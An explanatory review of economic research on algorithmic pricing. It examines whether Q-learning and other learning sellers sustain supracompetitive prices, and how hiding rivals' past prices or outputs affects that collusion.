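# What pricing agents can see of their rivals' past prices, and how that affects supracompetitive pricing

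## Why seeing rivals' past prices matters for keeping prices high

Algorithmic pricing means letting software set the price of a good, usually to maximise the seller's profit. It is common in online retail. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped set the prices of roughly a third of the top 1,600 products on Amazon. Some of this software follows fixed rules that a person wrote. Other programs learn by trial and error. They try prices, record how much each one earned, and shift towards the ones that earned more.

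Since the late 2000s, researchers have set learning programs against one another in simulated markets, and prices have often settled above the competitive level, even though nobody told the programs to cooperate and they could not communicate. A common explanation is that each program learns to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of its own, which makes cutting prices unprofitable. This retaliation seems to require that a program can see what its rivals charged, so the high prices might go away if competition authorities could keep rivals' prices out of the software. Older economic research on human sellers gives reasons to expect this and some reasons to doubt it.

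### Two sellers and the temptation to undercut

In a simple pricing game, two shops sell similar goods and set their prices at the same time each morning, without consulting each other. At the competitive price, neither shop could increase that day's profit by changing only its own price. This is the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. It can be above cost because some customers will pay a little more at the shop they prefer. Any price above the competitive one is supracompetitive, however it came about. The monopoly price maximises the shops' combined profit, as if a single owner ran both. In the simulated market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which several later studies copied, a unit costs 1 to supply, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92.

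Both shops earn more at the monopoly price than at the competitive price, but each can earn even more by undercutting the other. Say each shop earns 10 a day when both charge the competitive price and 15 when both charge the monopoly price. A shop that undercuts while the other keeps its price high takes many of the other's customers and earns 20. If the shops competed for only one day, both would cut their prices and earn 10. When they compete every day, a cut today can reduce a shop's later earnings, and this can keep prices high. The folk theorem, a result in game theory, shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes in this way, including high prices.

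Sellers can reach high prices by making a deal, and competition law in most countries focuses on evidence of one. They can also reach high prices without a deal, through tacit collusion. In the OECD definition that Bichler and colleagues quote, each seller picks its own most profitable strategy but recognises that its profit depends on what the others do. The US Supreme Court has called tacit collusion "not in itself unlawful", in a passage reproduced in *Antitrust 101 tacit collusion*, a guide by the law firm Winston & Strawn. Programs that arrive at high prices by themselves are, at first sight at least, a case of tacit collusion.

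### Why a price cut has to come to light

A shop avoids undercutting its rival when it expects the rival to notice the cut and respond by lowering its own price for long enough to hurt. Information about past prices directly affects whether the rival notices, and the rest depends on that. The rival can't respond to a cut it hasn't noticed, so a shop that can hide a cut has no response to fear.

*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) treats enforcing a cartel as a problem of detecting secret price cuts. A member who can break the agreement in secret earns more than one who keeps it, but once rivals detect the cut, they match it and the advantage disappears. If detection is slow or incomplete, the cartel has to keep prices not much above the competitive level, so that members gain little by cheating.

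In Stigler's theory, sellers deal privately with their larger buyers, so they have to infer a rival's discounts from the customers they lose, even though customers also leave for ordinary reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to losing 20 of 50 rounds of dice, when chance would predict 15, and having to decide whether the die is unfair. Discounts to many small buyers are harder to hide. If a rival has a 1 per cent chance of hearing about each discount, a seller who gives it to 100 customers has a 63 per cent chance of being discovered.

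A shop that posts its prices on a website cannot hide them from rivals. Calvano and colleagues note that Amazon's programming interface lets a seller retrieve the current and past prices of any product with a simple query. On Stigler's reasoning, this visibility should make high prices easier to sustain in online markets, and hiding prices should make high prices harder to sustain.

Economists do not accept as a general rule that seeing rivals' past prices helps keep prices high. Sugaya and Wolitzky, in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, point to cartels that worked to keep their members' actions and results private, and show that privacy can sometimes raise a cartel's profits. A firm that knows more about its rivals can also find a more profitable way to cheat them.

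### How patient the sellers must be

A little algebra shows how much detection matters. Let N be a seller's profit per round when both sellers compete, C its profit when both keep the high price, and D its profit in a round when it undercuts and the rival does not. Let the discount factor δ be the value today of one unit of profit that arrives a round later, so a seller with a higher δ cares more about future profit. Let r be the probability that the rival notices a price cut, and suppose that a rival who notices charges the competitive price from then on.

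A single cut gains D − C at once. With probability r it also costs C − N in every later round, and the value today of that stream of losses is δ(C − N)/(1 − δ). Keeping the high price is at least as good as cutting when

D − C ≤ r × δ(C − N) / (1 − δ)

and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + r(C − N)).

A seller who cuts its price and goes unpunished faces the same choice in the next round, so the condition also rules out repeated cuts. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) states the condition in this form. The r in a seller's condition describes how well its rival can see past prices. A seller that sees the market poorly therefore threatens high prices mainly because it tempts the other seller to cut.

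With the profits from before (N = 10, C = 15, D = 20), an agent that cuts its price gains 5 once and, if the rival notices, loses 5 in every later round. If the rival notices every cut (r = 1), high prices are sustainable for any δ of 0.50 or more. The threshold rises to 0.83 at r = 0.2 and 0.95 at r = 0.05. At r = 0, no level of patience below δ = 1 is enough.

A seller with δ = 0.95, a standard value in the simulations, would keep the high price as long as its rival noticed slightly more than one price cut in twenty. The theory therefore predicts that high prices will collapse among sellers this patient only if they miss almost all of each other's price cuts, which is one reason to doubt that hiding some of the data would do much to lower prices.

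The formula makes strong assumptions. It assumes punishment is permanent; if it ended after a few rounds, a price cut would lose the seller less profit and the threshold would be higher. It also assumes a rival never mistakes a slump in demand for a price cut. If such mistakes were possible, permanent punishment would eventually end cooperation even though nobody had cut prices, which is why price wars are temporary in the classic model by Green and Porter (1984). Keppo and colleagues also allow only two prices, the high one and the competitive one, so D in their model is the profit from dropping all the way to the competitive price. Meeting the condition means high prices can last, but it doesn't guarantee that two sellers would reach them, especially two programs that start out knowing nothing about the market.

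### Q-learning, and how the state fixes what an agent can see

Most of the early simulations use Q-learning, a method that Watkins proposed in 1989. A Q-learning agent keeps a table. Each row stands for a state, meaning a situation that the agent can tell apart from others, and each column for a price it may charge. The cell holds an estimate, written Q(s, p), of the total discounted profit from charging price p in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. After every round the agent revises one cell, the one it has just used:

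new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, p′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the agent's new state, and the maximum is the highest entry in the row for s′. The learning rate α sets the weight of new evidence against old; Calvano and colleagues mostly use 0.15.

Punishment can affect the table through the last term. Suppose, with the same profits and δ = 0.95, that both agents are charging the high price, so staying there is worth 15/(1 − 0.95) = 300. One agent happens to try a cut and earns 20. If its state includes last round's prices, it moves to the row for "low price from me, high price from my rival". If the rival has been answering cuts, past losses will have lowered the entries in that row, say to 270 at best. The evidence on the cut is then 20 + 0.95 × 270 = 276.5, which is less than 300, so the agent lowers its estimate of the cut's value. A stateless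 agent has only one row, whose best entry is still 300, so the evidence on the same cut is 20 + 0.95 × 300 = 305, and cutting looks better than staying. The rival needs a state too, because it can't store a rule for answering a cut unless its table has a separate row for rounds that follow one.

An agent that always chose the price with the highest estimate would learn nothing about other prices, so it must also explore. In each round it picks a price at random with a probability that falls over time. In the main simulations of Calvano and colleagues, that probability starts at 100 per cent, is still 37 per cent after 250,000 rounds, and drops below 2 per cent after a million. Retaliation is hard to learn early on. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that a rival pricing at random punishes nobody, so the best response to it cannot be a collusive strategy. Each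 agent's opponent also changes as it learns, and no general theorem guarantees that two such agents will converge, so researchers run the simulation and check whether they did.

The definition of the state determines what an agent can observe. In the standard version, the state is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices, each agent's table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The agents have perfect monitoring, meaning each knows exactly what the other charged. *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) instead studies sellers that choose quantities. The state is only the last market price, which also depends on random shifts in demand, so an agent often cannot tell whether a rival produced more or demand was weak.

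That change also shrinks the table to 555 cells. An agent with fewer cells tries each one more often, so hiding information can help it learn better while weakening retaliation. A difference in prices between two information conditions can come from either effect, and simply comparing the prices will not separate them.

### Measuring high prices and naming their cause

The usual yardstick is the profit gain, which rescales average profit so that 0 is the competitive outcome and 1 the monopoly outcome:

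profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If competitive profit is 10 and monopoly profit is 15, an average profit of 14 is a profit gain of 0.8. A price index applies the same calculation to prices. The two measures can differ because profit changes little near the monopoly price. In the standard market of Calvano and colleagues, two sellers pricing halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices have a price index of 0.5 but a profit gain of about 0.7. Papers use the name "collusion index" for both.

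Neither number shows why prices are high. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call collusion genuine when a reward-punishment strategy keeps prices high. Under such a strategy, agents keep their prices high while their rivals do, answer a cut with cuts, and later return to the high price. They call collusion spurious when agents leave prices high "simply because they are missing opportunities to earn more". The distinction matters for hiding rivals' past prices, because hiding them could prevent retaliation but would not teach an agent that undercutting is profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute that the retaliation deters price cuts. They confirm that trained agents answer a cut with cuts, but find that a better-chosen cut would usually have been profitable anyway.

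### What "seeing a rival's prices" can mean

How well an agent can observe its rivals' prices varies in several ways, and a study that varies one may reveal little about the others. The most basic difference is whether the agent's state includes rivals' prices at all. If it does, the information may be exact, or it may be a noisy signal, like the market price in the quantity-setting model. It may also be current or out of date. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, study sellers that change prices at different times, and compare agents that see the rival's current price with agents that see only the rival's average price since their own last change.

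An agent's memory can cover one past round or many, but a longer memory gives it much more to learn. With 15 possible prices, remembering both sellers' prices for two rounds requires a table with 50,625 rows. Sellers may also differ in which price histories they see. Keppo and colleagues, whose agents are language models, include a market in which one seller gets its rival's price history and the rival gets only its own.

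Information about customers is different from information about rivals' prices, though policy debates often conflate the two. Less information about customers does not always mean more competition. In *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, Wang and Ye (2026) let Q-learning agents see each other's last prices throughout and varied only what a third party told them about the level of demand. Patient agents earned higher profits when told nothing about demand than when told everything, whereas standard theory predicts the reverse for sellers that patient.

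Two questions remain open at this point. The first is whether hiding rivals' past prices from learning sellers lowers the prices they charge, and by how much under each of these conditions. The second is whether we can learn anything about petrol stations, landlords and online shops from simulated sellers that use small tables and hundreds of thousands of practice rounds.

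## Q-learning sellers that see every past price

In the best-known simulation of learning sellers, published by Calvano and colleagues in 2020, each agent sees all of last round's prices. Calvano and colleagues wanted to find out why such agents price high, which earlier simulations had left unclear. In 2008, for example, Waltman and Kaymak had found high prices among Q-learning sellers with no memory of past actions. Sellers without memory can't punish a rival, so these may have failed to learn what was best for them. Calvano and colleagues let their agents finish learning, then forced one to cut its price and watched what both did next.

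### The market and the learning schedule

Two sellers offer similar products, and customers can also buy neither. The quantity that seller 1 sells in a round is

q₁ = exp((a − p₁)/μ) / [exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

and seller 2's formula mirrors it. Economists call this logit demand and often use it to study real industries. Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, a = 2 is the quality of each product, and a₀ = 0 is the appeal of buying nothing. The last parameter, μ = 1/4, measures how different the products are. The smaller it is, the more customers switch over a small price difference. A unit costs 1, so seller 1 earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁. Each seller earns about 0.22 a round at the competitive price of 1.47 and about 0.34 at the monopoly price of 1.92.

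The agents choose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97, which do not include the exact competitive price. Profit gains in this market are given on a scale where 0 per cent is the competitive profit and 100 per cent is the monopoly profit. If two agents both charged the nearest available price above the competitive one, their profit gain would already be about 12 per cent, so a gain of that size means little.

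The agents use the standard table of 225 states and a discount factor of 0.95. At the start, every cell holds the long-run profit the agent would earn if its rival chose prices at random forever. In round t, the agent explores with probability e^(−βt). In the main setting, β is 0.000004, so random choices alone bring an agent to each cell about 20 times.

Calvano and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times. A run ended when neither agent had changed its preferred price in any of the 225 states for 100,000 rounds in a row, or after a billion rounds at most. Nearly all runs met the first condition, typically after hundreds of thousands of rounds.

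### How high the prices went

The profit gain was 85 per cent in the main setting. Calvano and colleagues also tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, and the average gain stayed between 70 and 90 per cent. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely reached the monopoly level.

In 28 per cent of the runs within one setting, both agents ended up charging the same constant price, and in another 37 per cent they charged different constant prices. In the rest, prices cycled, usually over two rounds. The 12 per cent of runs with longer cycles had the lowest profit gain, at 79 per cent.

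Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, translated the original Fortran program into Python and obtained the same range of 70 to 90 per cent and the same pattern of price war and recovery after a forced price cut. The original results are therefore unlikely to come from a programming error, but the replication doesn't test whether the design resembles a real market.

If retaliation holds prices up, agents that value future profits less should price lower, and they did. As the discount factor δ fell, the profit gain declined smoothly to 16 per cent at δ = 0.35. In this market, a threat of permanent retaliation could sustain the monopoly price only for δ above roughly 0.40. The gain had almost vanished at about that threshold, as theory predicts, though it began to fall at much higher values of δ. Below 0.35 it rose slightly, contrary to the theory. Calvano and colleagues attribute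 this rise to a side effect of the updating formula, in which a lower δ also gives new evidence more weight relative to old.

### The forced price-cut test

In runs where both agents settled on the same price, that price was most often 1.78. At that price, each agent earned about 0.32 a round.

In round 1, the experimenters force one agent to charge the price that would earn it the most in that single round, about 1.6. The other agent follows its own table. The last prices it saw were both 1.78, so it charges 1.78 again. The agent that cut its price earns about 0.35, a tenth more than before, and its rival's profit drops to about 0.24.

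In round 2 the override ends and both agents follow their tables. The rival lowers its price by 13 per cent, to about 1.54. The cutter moves down to about 1.55 instead of going back to 1.78, and each seller earns roughly 0.25.

From round 3 both prices rise in steps, usually returning to their starting levels after five to seven rounds. The agents never learned to retaliate permanently. Calvano and colleagues explain that if they had, the agents explored at random so often that one would soon have cut its price by accident and trapped both in a long price war.

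To judge whether the cut was profitable, Calvano and colleagues compared the cutter's total discounted profits from round 1 onwards with what it would have earned by not cutting. They could calculate both exactly because the program contains both agents' complete rules. A cut from 1.78 reduced the cutter's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average. In runs where both agents had settled on one common price, cuts lost money more than 95 per cent of the time. Across all runs, including those with cycles, the online appendix puts the share at 92 to 94 per cent.

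The size of the cut had little effect on the prices that followed. In round 2, the cutter raised its price after a deep cut to 1.43 and lowered it by a further 11 per cent after a shallow cut to 1.74, and in both cases both agents' prices ended up near 1.55. After the shallow cut, both prices first fell much further, whereas a system that merely drifted back to its resting point would have risen from 1.74 towards 1.78.

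The cutter's own behaviour is another sign of punishment. In round 2 it kept its price low even though its rival's last price was still high, so it was responding to its own cut. Trying to win back customers might explain why a seller lowers its price after a rival's cut, but Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues point out in a 2019 draft of the same paper that it can't explain the cutter's low price, because the cutter had no lost customers to win back.

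An agent that loses money by cutting its price might still profit from some other change of behaviour. To check this, Calvano and colleagues held one agent's final rule fixed and calculated the true long-run value to the other agent of every price in every state. In half of the runs, each agent was playing a best response to the other at the prices they had reached, which is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that a better-chosen cut would usually have been profitable. Calvano and colleagues' figures are partly consistent with that, since at least one agent could have done better in the other half of the runs. Averaged over all runs, though, an agent gave up only 0.2 per cent of its discounted profit by not playing the best response.

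The agents did less well in states they rarely visited. Over all 225 states the average loss was 1.8 per cent, and almost no pair played best responses in every state. A seller that calculated its best response might therefore do better by abandoning a price war partway through, but these agents continue because they choose the price with the highest value in their Q-tables.

### More sellers and less tidy markets

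The profit gain fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four. Part of the decline came from poorer learning, because a table that records the prices of four sellers has over 750,000 cells and Calvano and colleagues had kept the exploration schedule the same. When they let three sellers explore for longer and learn more gradually, the gain recovered to 75 per cent. Price wars also lasted longer with more sellers, about 12 rounds with three and 18 with four.

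Differences between the sellers reduced the profit gain less. Calvano and colleagues lowered one seller's unit cost in steps from 1 to 0.25, and the profit gain fell from 85 to 71 per cent. At a cost of 0.25, that seller would make 72 per cent of sales under competitive pricing. The agents split the extra profit in favour of the higher-cost seller, although maximising joint profit would have required that seller to sell less.

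Random swings in demand, which the agents could not see before setting prices, reduced the gain to 80 per cent when the swings were mild and 70 per cent when they were strong. These agents still saw each other's exact prices, so they could not mistake low demand for a rival's price cut.

High prices were hardest to explain by punishment in a market that one seller kept entering and leaving at random. The profit gain was still 57 to 58 per cent, but after a forced price cut the other agents lowered their prices by less than 1 per cent on average. Calvano and colleagues found that the cut was profitable in more than half of the cases. In those cases, something other than retaliation kept prices high, even though the agents could see every active rival's last price.

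### Remembering more, or less

A memory of one round is enough to carry out a punishment that lasts six, because the low prices in each round of a price war indicate how far the war has gone. Each pair of low prices has its own row in the table, and that row can hold the next step back up to the original prices.

The 2019 draft by Calvano and colleagues illustrates this with only two prices, high and low, which give four possible states. Suppose both agents charge the high price if their last prices matched, whether high or low, and the low price if they differed. If one agent cuts its price, the prices differ, so both charge the low price in the next round. Their prices then match, so both return to the high price after exactly one round of punishment. Game theorists call this rule win-stay lose-shift, and *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), which studies Q-learning agents in a simplified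 market, finds that the most successful agents learn it.

The rule works only if an agent sees its own last price as well as its rival's. An agent that saw only its rival's price could not tell a round in which both prices were high from one in which it had undercut its rival, so it would not join in the punishment for undercutting.

Agents with no memory, the stateless agents of a later section, reached a profit gain of only 18.5 per cent in a test by Calvano and colleagues, who also changed the learning settings. A longer memory requires a far larger table. Calvano and colleagues argue that agents may lose little by remembering just one round, because there are so many possible price pairs that one round can hold much of the information in a longer history.

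### Sellers that take turns

Memory matters differently when sellers take turns setting prices. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, studied a market where two sellers alternate and each price stands for two rounds. Their products are identical and cost nothing to make. Customers buy 1 − p units at the lower price p, all from the cheaper seller, or half from each if the prices are equal. The sellers choose from seven evenly spaced prices between 0 and 1, inclusive. If both charge the monopoly price of 1/2, each earns 0.125 a round.

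An agent in this market sees only its rival's latest price, so its table has 49 cells. The agent has to compete against that price in the coming round, so it needs the price for ordinary price-setting as well as for retaliation. Klein sets the competitive benchmark at a profit of 0.061, the average in a cycle where the sellers undercut each other step by step down to the lowest price and then start again from the top.

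In 667 of 1,000 runs, the agents ended with profits above that benchmark and strategies that were best responses to each other. In 241 of these runs, they charged the monopoly price of 1/2. Klein repeated the forced price-cut test on those 241 pairs. The cut set off a downward price spiral in which the cutter lost more profit than it had gained, and after a few rounds the price jumped back to 1/2.

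When Klein let the agents see their own last price as well, average profits rose moderately, but learning took longer and fewer runs ended in equilibrium. Klein argues that taking turns already lets agents punish by undercutting, so a longer history adds little.

With 25 possible prices instead of seven, hardly any run ended in equilibrium. The agents undercut each other in small steps until one of them, always the same one, raised its price sharply. The other benefited without having to raise its own price first. Average profits stayed above the benchmark even though one agent could have earned more.

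Siegieda (2026), in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, reran the seven-price market and varied what one agent could see. That agent saw nothing, its rival's latest price, or both its rival's latest price and its own last price, which Siegieda calls a two-period memory. The other agent always saw its rival's latest price. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 runs that ended in each outcome.

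| Final price | Other agent sees rival's price | Other agent sees nothing | Other agent sees both prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0 | 74.2 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 1/2 (monopoly) | 25.2 | 8.4 | 51.2 |
| 2/3 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Price cycles | 29.5 | 0 | 5.0 |

Prices became steadier when one agent saw no past prices, and Siegieda concludes that unequal memory stabilises collusion. In three-quarters of those runs, however, the steady price was 1/6, one step above cost. That price is competitive in the sense used here, because neither seller could gain in a single round by moving away from it. Weighted by number of runs, the average price fell from about 0.42 to 0.23. The paper's figures therefore show lower prices with the memoryless agent than in the first column, although Siegieda ranks them higher in the text.

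This is fairly direct evidence that seeing a rival's price matters, and one blind seller was enough to produce the drop. It also matches the theory, in which a seller is tempted to cut its price when its rival can't see the cut. But about a quarter of the runs with a blind seller stayed at 1/3 or higher, and those runs look like spurious collusion. The blind seller can't have kept prices up by retaliating, because it charges the same price whatever happens. At a price of 1/2, the seller that could see was earning 0.125 a round. By dropping to 1/3, it would have taken the whole market and earned 0.222 a round for as long as the other's price didn't change.

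Letting one agent see more past prices doubled the share of runs at the monopoly price. The average price stayed at about 0.44 because many of the price cycles that disappeared had also kept prices high.

Klein infers that a ban on using competitors' prices would prevent collusion among agents like these. But Klein also warns that other pricing software can reach high prices because it ignores competitors and so underestimates how readily customers switch.

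### Is the retaliation really punishment?

Many researchers have concluded from the forced price-cut test that Q-learning agents collude in the economist's sense. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, forced price rises instead and found that these set off price wars too. They also found that agents sometimes settle on outcomes worse than the competitive one and then punish departures from them.

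The usual interpretation of price wars as punishment does not easily explain a war that follows a price increase, because a seller that raises its price alone already loses customers to its rival. If agents start a price war after any unexpected price, the war that follows a price cut may be part of a general reaction to unfamiliar states that only resembles cartel enforcement.

Calvano and colleagues had already reported in their appendix that agents also respond to price rises, though less harshly than to large cuts. This behaviour is consistent with the theory of repeated games. Win-stay lose-shift, for example, reacts to any difference between the two prices, including one caused by a price rise, and still makes cutting unprofitable. Threats of retaliation can sustain bad outcomes as well as good ones, and Epivent and Lambin accept that the behaviour they found can occur in equilibrium.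 Whether a price cut is profitable depends on what happens after it, whatever else the agents react to, so the profit calculations still hold, at least for the cuts that Calvano and colleagues tried.

More evidence supports Calvano and colleagues. Across the learning settings, harsher responses to a price cut were correlated with higher profit gains (0.76). In a later paper, *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, Calvano and colleagues reaffirm that agents that explore at random learn genuine collusion.

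The calculations do not show how prices became high. Rivals' reactions can make a price cut unprofitable at the end of a run without having caused prices to rise during it. In a conference paper, Lambin argues that prices rise because the agents learn simultaneously, and that the apparent punishment of price cuts is spurious. If Lambin is right, hiding rivals' prices could remove these reactions and still leave much of the price increase in place.

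Even if the punishment is genuine, it may not depend on seeing the rival's price. In the forced test, the agent that cut its price kept it low afterwards. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that agents can learn schemes that rely entirely on such self-punishment, so high prices can last without either agent reacting to the other's price.

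## Q-learning sellers that see only a noisy market signal

Sellers often cannot see what their rivals did and have to infer it from a market price that other factors also affect. Calvano and colleagues give intraday electricity trading and financial markets with insider information as examples. A rule that kept rivals' prices or outputs out of pricing software would put more sellers in this position. Calvano and colleagues simulated such a market partly to see whether hiding this information would stop learning agents from colluding. The agents still colluded, though the lack of information lowered their profits.

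### Price wars that follow bad luck

The simulation adapts Green and Porter's 1984 model. Each seller chooses how much to produce, and the market price depends on total output and on demand, which varies at random. Sellers see the price but neither demand nor each other's output. Raising output corresponds to cutting a price in the earlier markets, because it earns a seller more as long as its rival keeps output low, and it costs the rival money.

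A low price can result from weak demand or a cheating rival, so sellers cannot punish only cheating. In Green and Porter's model, they hold output down while the price stays above a threshold. When it falls below, they produce more for several rounds, whatever the cause, and then return to the low output. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war follows a slump in demand. The wars are still necessary, because if sellers excused low prices that seemed to come from weak demand, one of them could expand output and the others would attribute the low price to demand. The wars also have to end, or one bad slump would end cooperation permanently.

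### The simulated market

Two Q-learning sellers make the same product at no cost, and the market price is

p = d − q₁ − q₂

where q₁ and q₂ are their outputs and d, the level of demand, is 290 or 310 with equal probability in every round. Each seller chooses among 15 outputs, from 70 to 105 in steps of 2.5. At the average demand of 300, the competitive output is 100 each, which gives a price of 100 and a profit of 10,000 per seller. Joint profit is highest at 75 each, where the price is 150 and each seller earns 11,250. Profit gains for this market put 0 per cent at 10,000 and 100 per cent at 11,250.

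An agent's state is only last round's market price, which can take 37 values from 80 to 170. The state doesn't include the agent's own last output, so a low price falls in the same row of its table whether the agent or its rival caused it. The learning rate, exploration schedule and discount factor of 0.95 match those of the price-setting study by the same economists, who again ran each setting 1,000 times.

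Suppose both sellers produce 75. The price is then 160 when demand is strong and 140 when it is weak. The price is also 140 if one seller expands to 95 while demand is strong. Even a seller that knew its own output could not always tell whether the price was low because demand was weak or because its rival had expanded. In either state, 7 of the rival's 15 possible outputs lead to a price that a different output could have produced in the other state.

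The agents reached an average profit gain of 76 per cent. Prices rose proportionally less, because profit in this market hardly changes near the monopoly output. If total output held steady, a 76 per cent gain would correspond to an average price of about 126, roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices.

### How a memory of one round can end a war

Agents that remember only one round cannot follow Green and Porter's rule, because they cannot count how many rounds a price war has lasted. Both sellers produce a lot during the war, which keeps the price below the threshold, so agents that see only the last round's price would continue the war forever.

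The trained agents instead use the price itself to gauge how far the price war has gone, much as the price-setting agents did. On average, their output falls smoothly as last round's price rises, so they expand output a lot after a deep fall in price and a little after a shallow one. After the harshest round of punishment, the price recovers a little, the agents respond with a milder punishment, and this repeats until price and output return to their starting levels.

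An invented rule shows the timing of the punishment. Demand stays at 300, and each agent produces 80 units when the last price was 140, plus 0.4 units for every unit by which the price fell short of 140. If one agent expands to 100 for a single round, the price drops to 120. Both then produce 88, and the price recovers to 124, then 127.2 and 129.8, closing a fifth of the remaining gap to 140 each round. The cheater gains 800 in the round when it expands and loses about 940 afterwards, discounted at 0.95. It raises its own output during the punishment too, because both agents see the same price and the rule uses nothing else.

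Calvano and colleagues tested the agents' actual rules by holding demand at one level, forcing one agent to expand output, and then letting both follow their Q-tables. This is the counterpart of the forced price-cut test. The agents punished the expansion and gradually returned to their earlier outputs. Punishment was harsher when demand was weak, because an expansion then pushes the price to levels that weak demand alone would not produce, whereas in strong demand the same expansion can look like an ordinary fall in demand.

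This test is less complete than the one in the price-setting study, because Calvano and colleagues do not calculate whether the expansion lost the cheater money overall. The invented rule, for example, deters a jump from 80 to 100, but a smaller step from 80 to 85 gains 275 and costs only about 180. The output test does not rule out profitable deviations like those that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found among price-setting agents.

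### What the noise costs

Random demand and a smaller Q-table also affect learning, so comparing 76 per cent with the result for agents that see everything would not isolate the effect of the noise. Calvano and colleagues therefore ran all four combinations of information and demand, then repeated them with larger shocks. The table gives the average profit gains in per cent.

| What each agent sees | No shocks | Demand of 290 or 310 | Five demand levels, 250 to 350 |
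|---|---|---|---|
| Both sellers' last outputs | 84.16 | 79.72 | 84.42 |
| Last market price only | 89.60 | 76.25 | 71.93 |

With the smaller shocks, agents that saw only the price lost 89.60 − 76.25 = 13.35 points when demand became random. Agents that saw both outputs lost 84.16 − 79.72 = 4.44 points. They could not mistake a slump for cheating, so their loss came from the other difficulties of random demand. The difference between the two losses, 8.91 points, is the effect of mistaking slumps for cheating. It amounts to about 111 per seller per round, or 1 per cent of profit.

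With the larger shocks, the price-only agents lost 89.60 − 71.93 = 17.67 points. The agents that saw both outputs gained 0.26, so the price-only agents lost 17.93 points relative to them, slightly more than the "about 17%" in the paper. Part of this difference may reflect a wider choice of outputs. Calvano and colleagues widened the choice to 27 outputs, from 60 to 125, to make room for bigger swings. But the two no-shock figures very probably come from the market with 15 outputs, because they match the earlier figures to the second decimal.

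Persistent demand shocks lowered the profit gain much less. With a correlation of 90 per cent from one round to the next, the price-only agents reached a profit gain of about 86 per cent. Calvano and colleagues consider even that persistence rather low, because firms tend to use algorithms where they can change decisions very often, so rounds can be very short.

They also point out that even fully rational sellers could not collude perfectly under imperfect monitoring. This holds in Green and Porter's general model but not in the simulated market. If both sellers produce 75, the price never falls below 140, even when demand is weak. They can therefore agree to start a price war only when the price falls below 140, and weak demand alone will never trigger one. If one seller expands by up to 20 units, its rival detects this only when demand is weak, which is half the time. The best such expansion,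 to 95, gains 1,100 on average, and each later round of competition costs 1,250. Putting these numbers and r = 0.5 into the patience condition from the first section gives a threshold of δ = 0.64, far below the agents' 0.95. A larger expansion is always detected and takes even less patience to deter. Patient sellers with long memories could therefore sustain the monopoly output here without any price wars. The learning agents' loss comes from what they learn with a short memory, and it need not carry over to better software.

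### Why seeing less raised profits

In the market without shocks, agents that saw only the price earned more than agents that saw both outputs (89.60 against 84.16 per cent). Calvano and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the table is smaller, so random exploration visits each cell more often. The other is that fewer states mean simpler strategies, which two agents may find easier to coordinate on. The four runs cannot distinguish between these explanations. More exploration doesn't necessarily help, because when both agents explore, each one's experiments add noise to what the other learns.

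Either way, hiding outputs gave the agents a smaller table as well as a worse signal. The subtraction above assumes that the smaller table has the same 5.44-point effect whether demand is random or steady. Its effect under random demand could be larger or smaller. For example, random demand makes each cell harder to estimate, so extra visits might help more, and the true effect of the confusion would then exceed 8.91 points.

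If a competition authority hid rivals' outputs from agents like these and changed nothing else, profit gains would fall from 79.72 to 76.25 per cent with the smaller shocks and from 84.42 to 71.93 per cent with the larger ones. Those falls of 3.5 and 12.5 points are net of whatever the agents gain from a simpler task. However, the software's designer sets the exploration schedule and, with the richer data, could let the agents explore for longer. Hiding the data would then reduce profit gains by more than these figures indicate.

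### Which signals let learners collude

Simulations can only try one kind of state at a time. *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2024) instead uses mathematical analysis to study a market where two sellers choose quantities and see a price with a random element. The sellers use actor-critic algorithms, which estimate the value of each action and gradually shift their current strategy towards the action with the highest estimate.

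Possnig compares two kinds of state, each with two values, A and B. A last-price state records whether the last price was above or below a cutoff. A direction-switching state changes to the other value after a low price and stays the same after a high one. If agents hold output down in A and raise it in B, a low price in A starts a price war and a low price in B ends it. The sellers therefore have to drive the price down together before they can cooperate again. This resembles win-stay lose-shift, except that the sellers respond to a noisy price instead of the rival's exact move.

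Learners with a last-price state can settle on the competitive output in every round, but in some markets, sufficiently patient learners with a direction-switching state never do. These markets also have a collusive equilibrium, with output below the competitive level in A and above it in B. The learners can reach this equilibrium if a further stability condition holds.

The reason lies in how an extra unit of output affects the next state. Learners move away from the competitive output when

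|b + δ × k × (S_AB + S_BA)| > 1.

Here b is the change in a seller's best one-round output when its rival produces one more unit. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, b is −1/2. S_AB is how much an extra unit of output raises the probability of moving from A to B, and S_BA is the same for moving from B to A. The positive number k depends on the sellers' profits and on how often the state changes.

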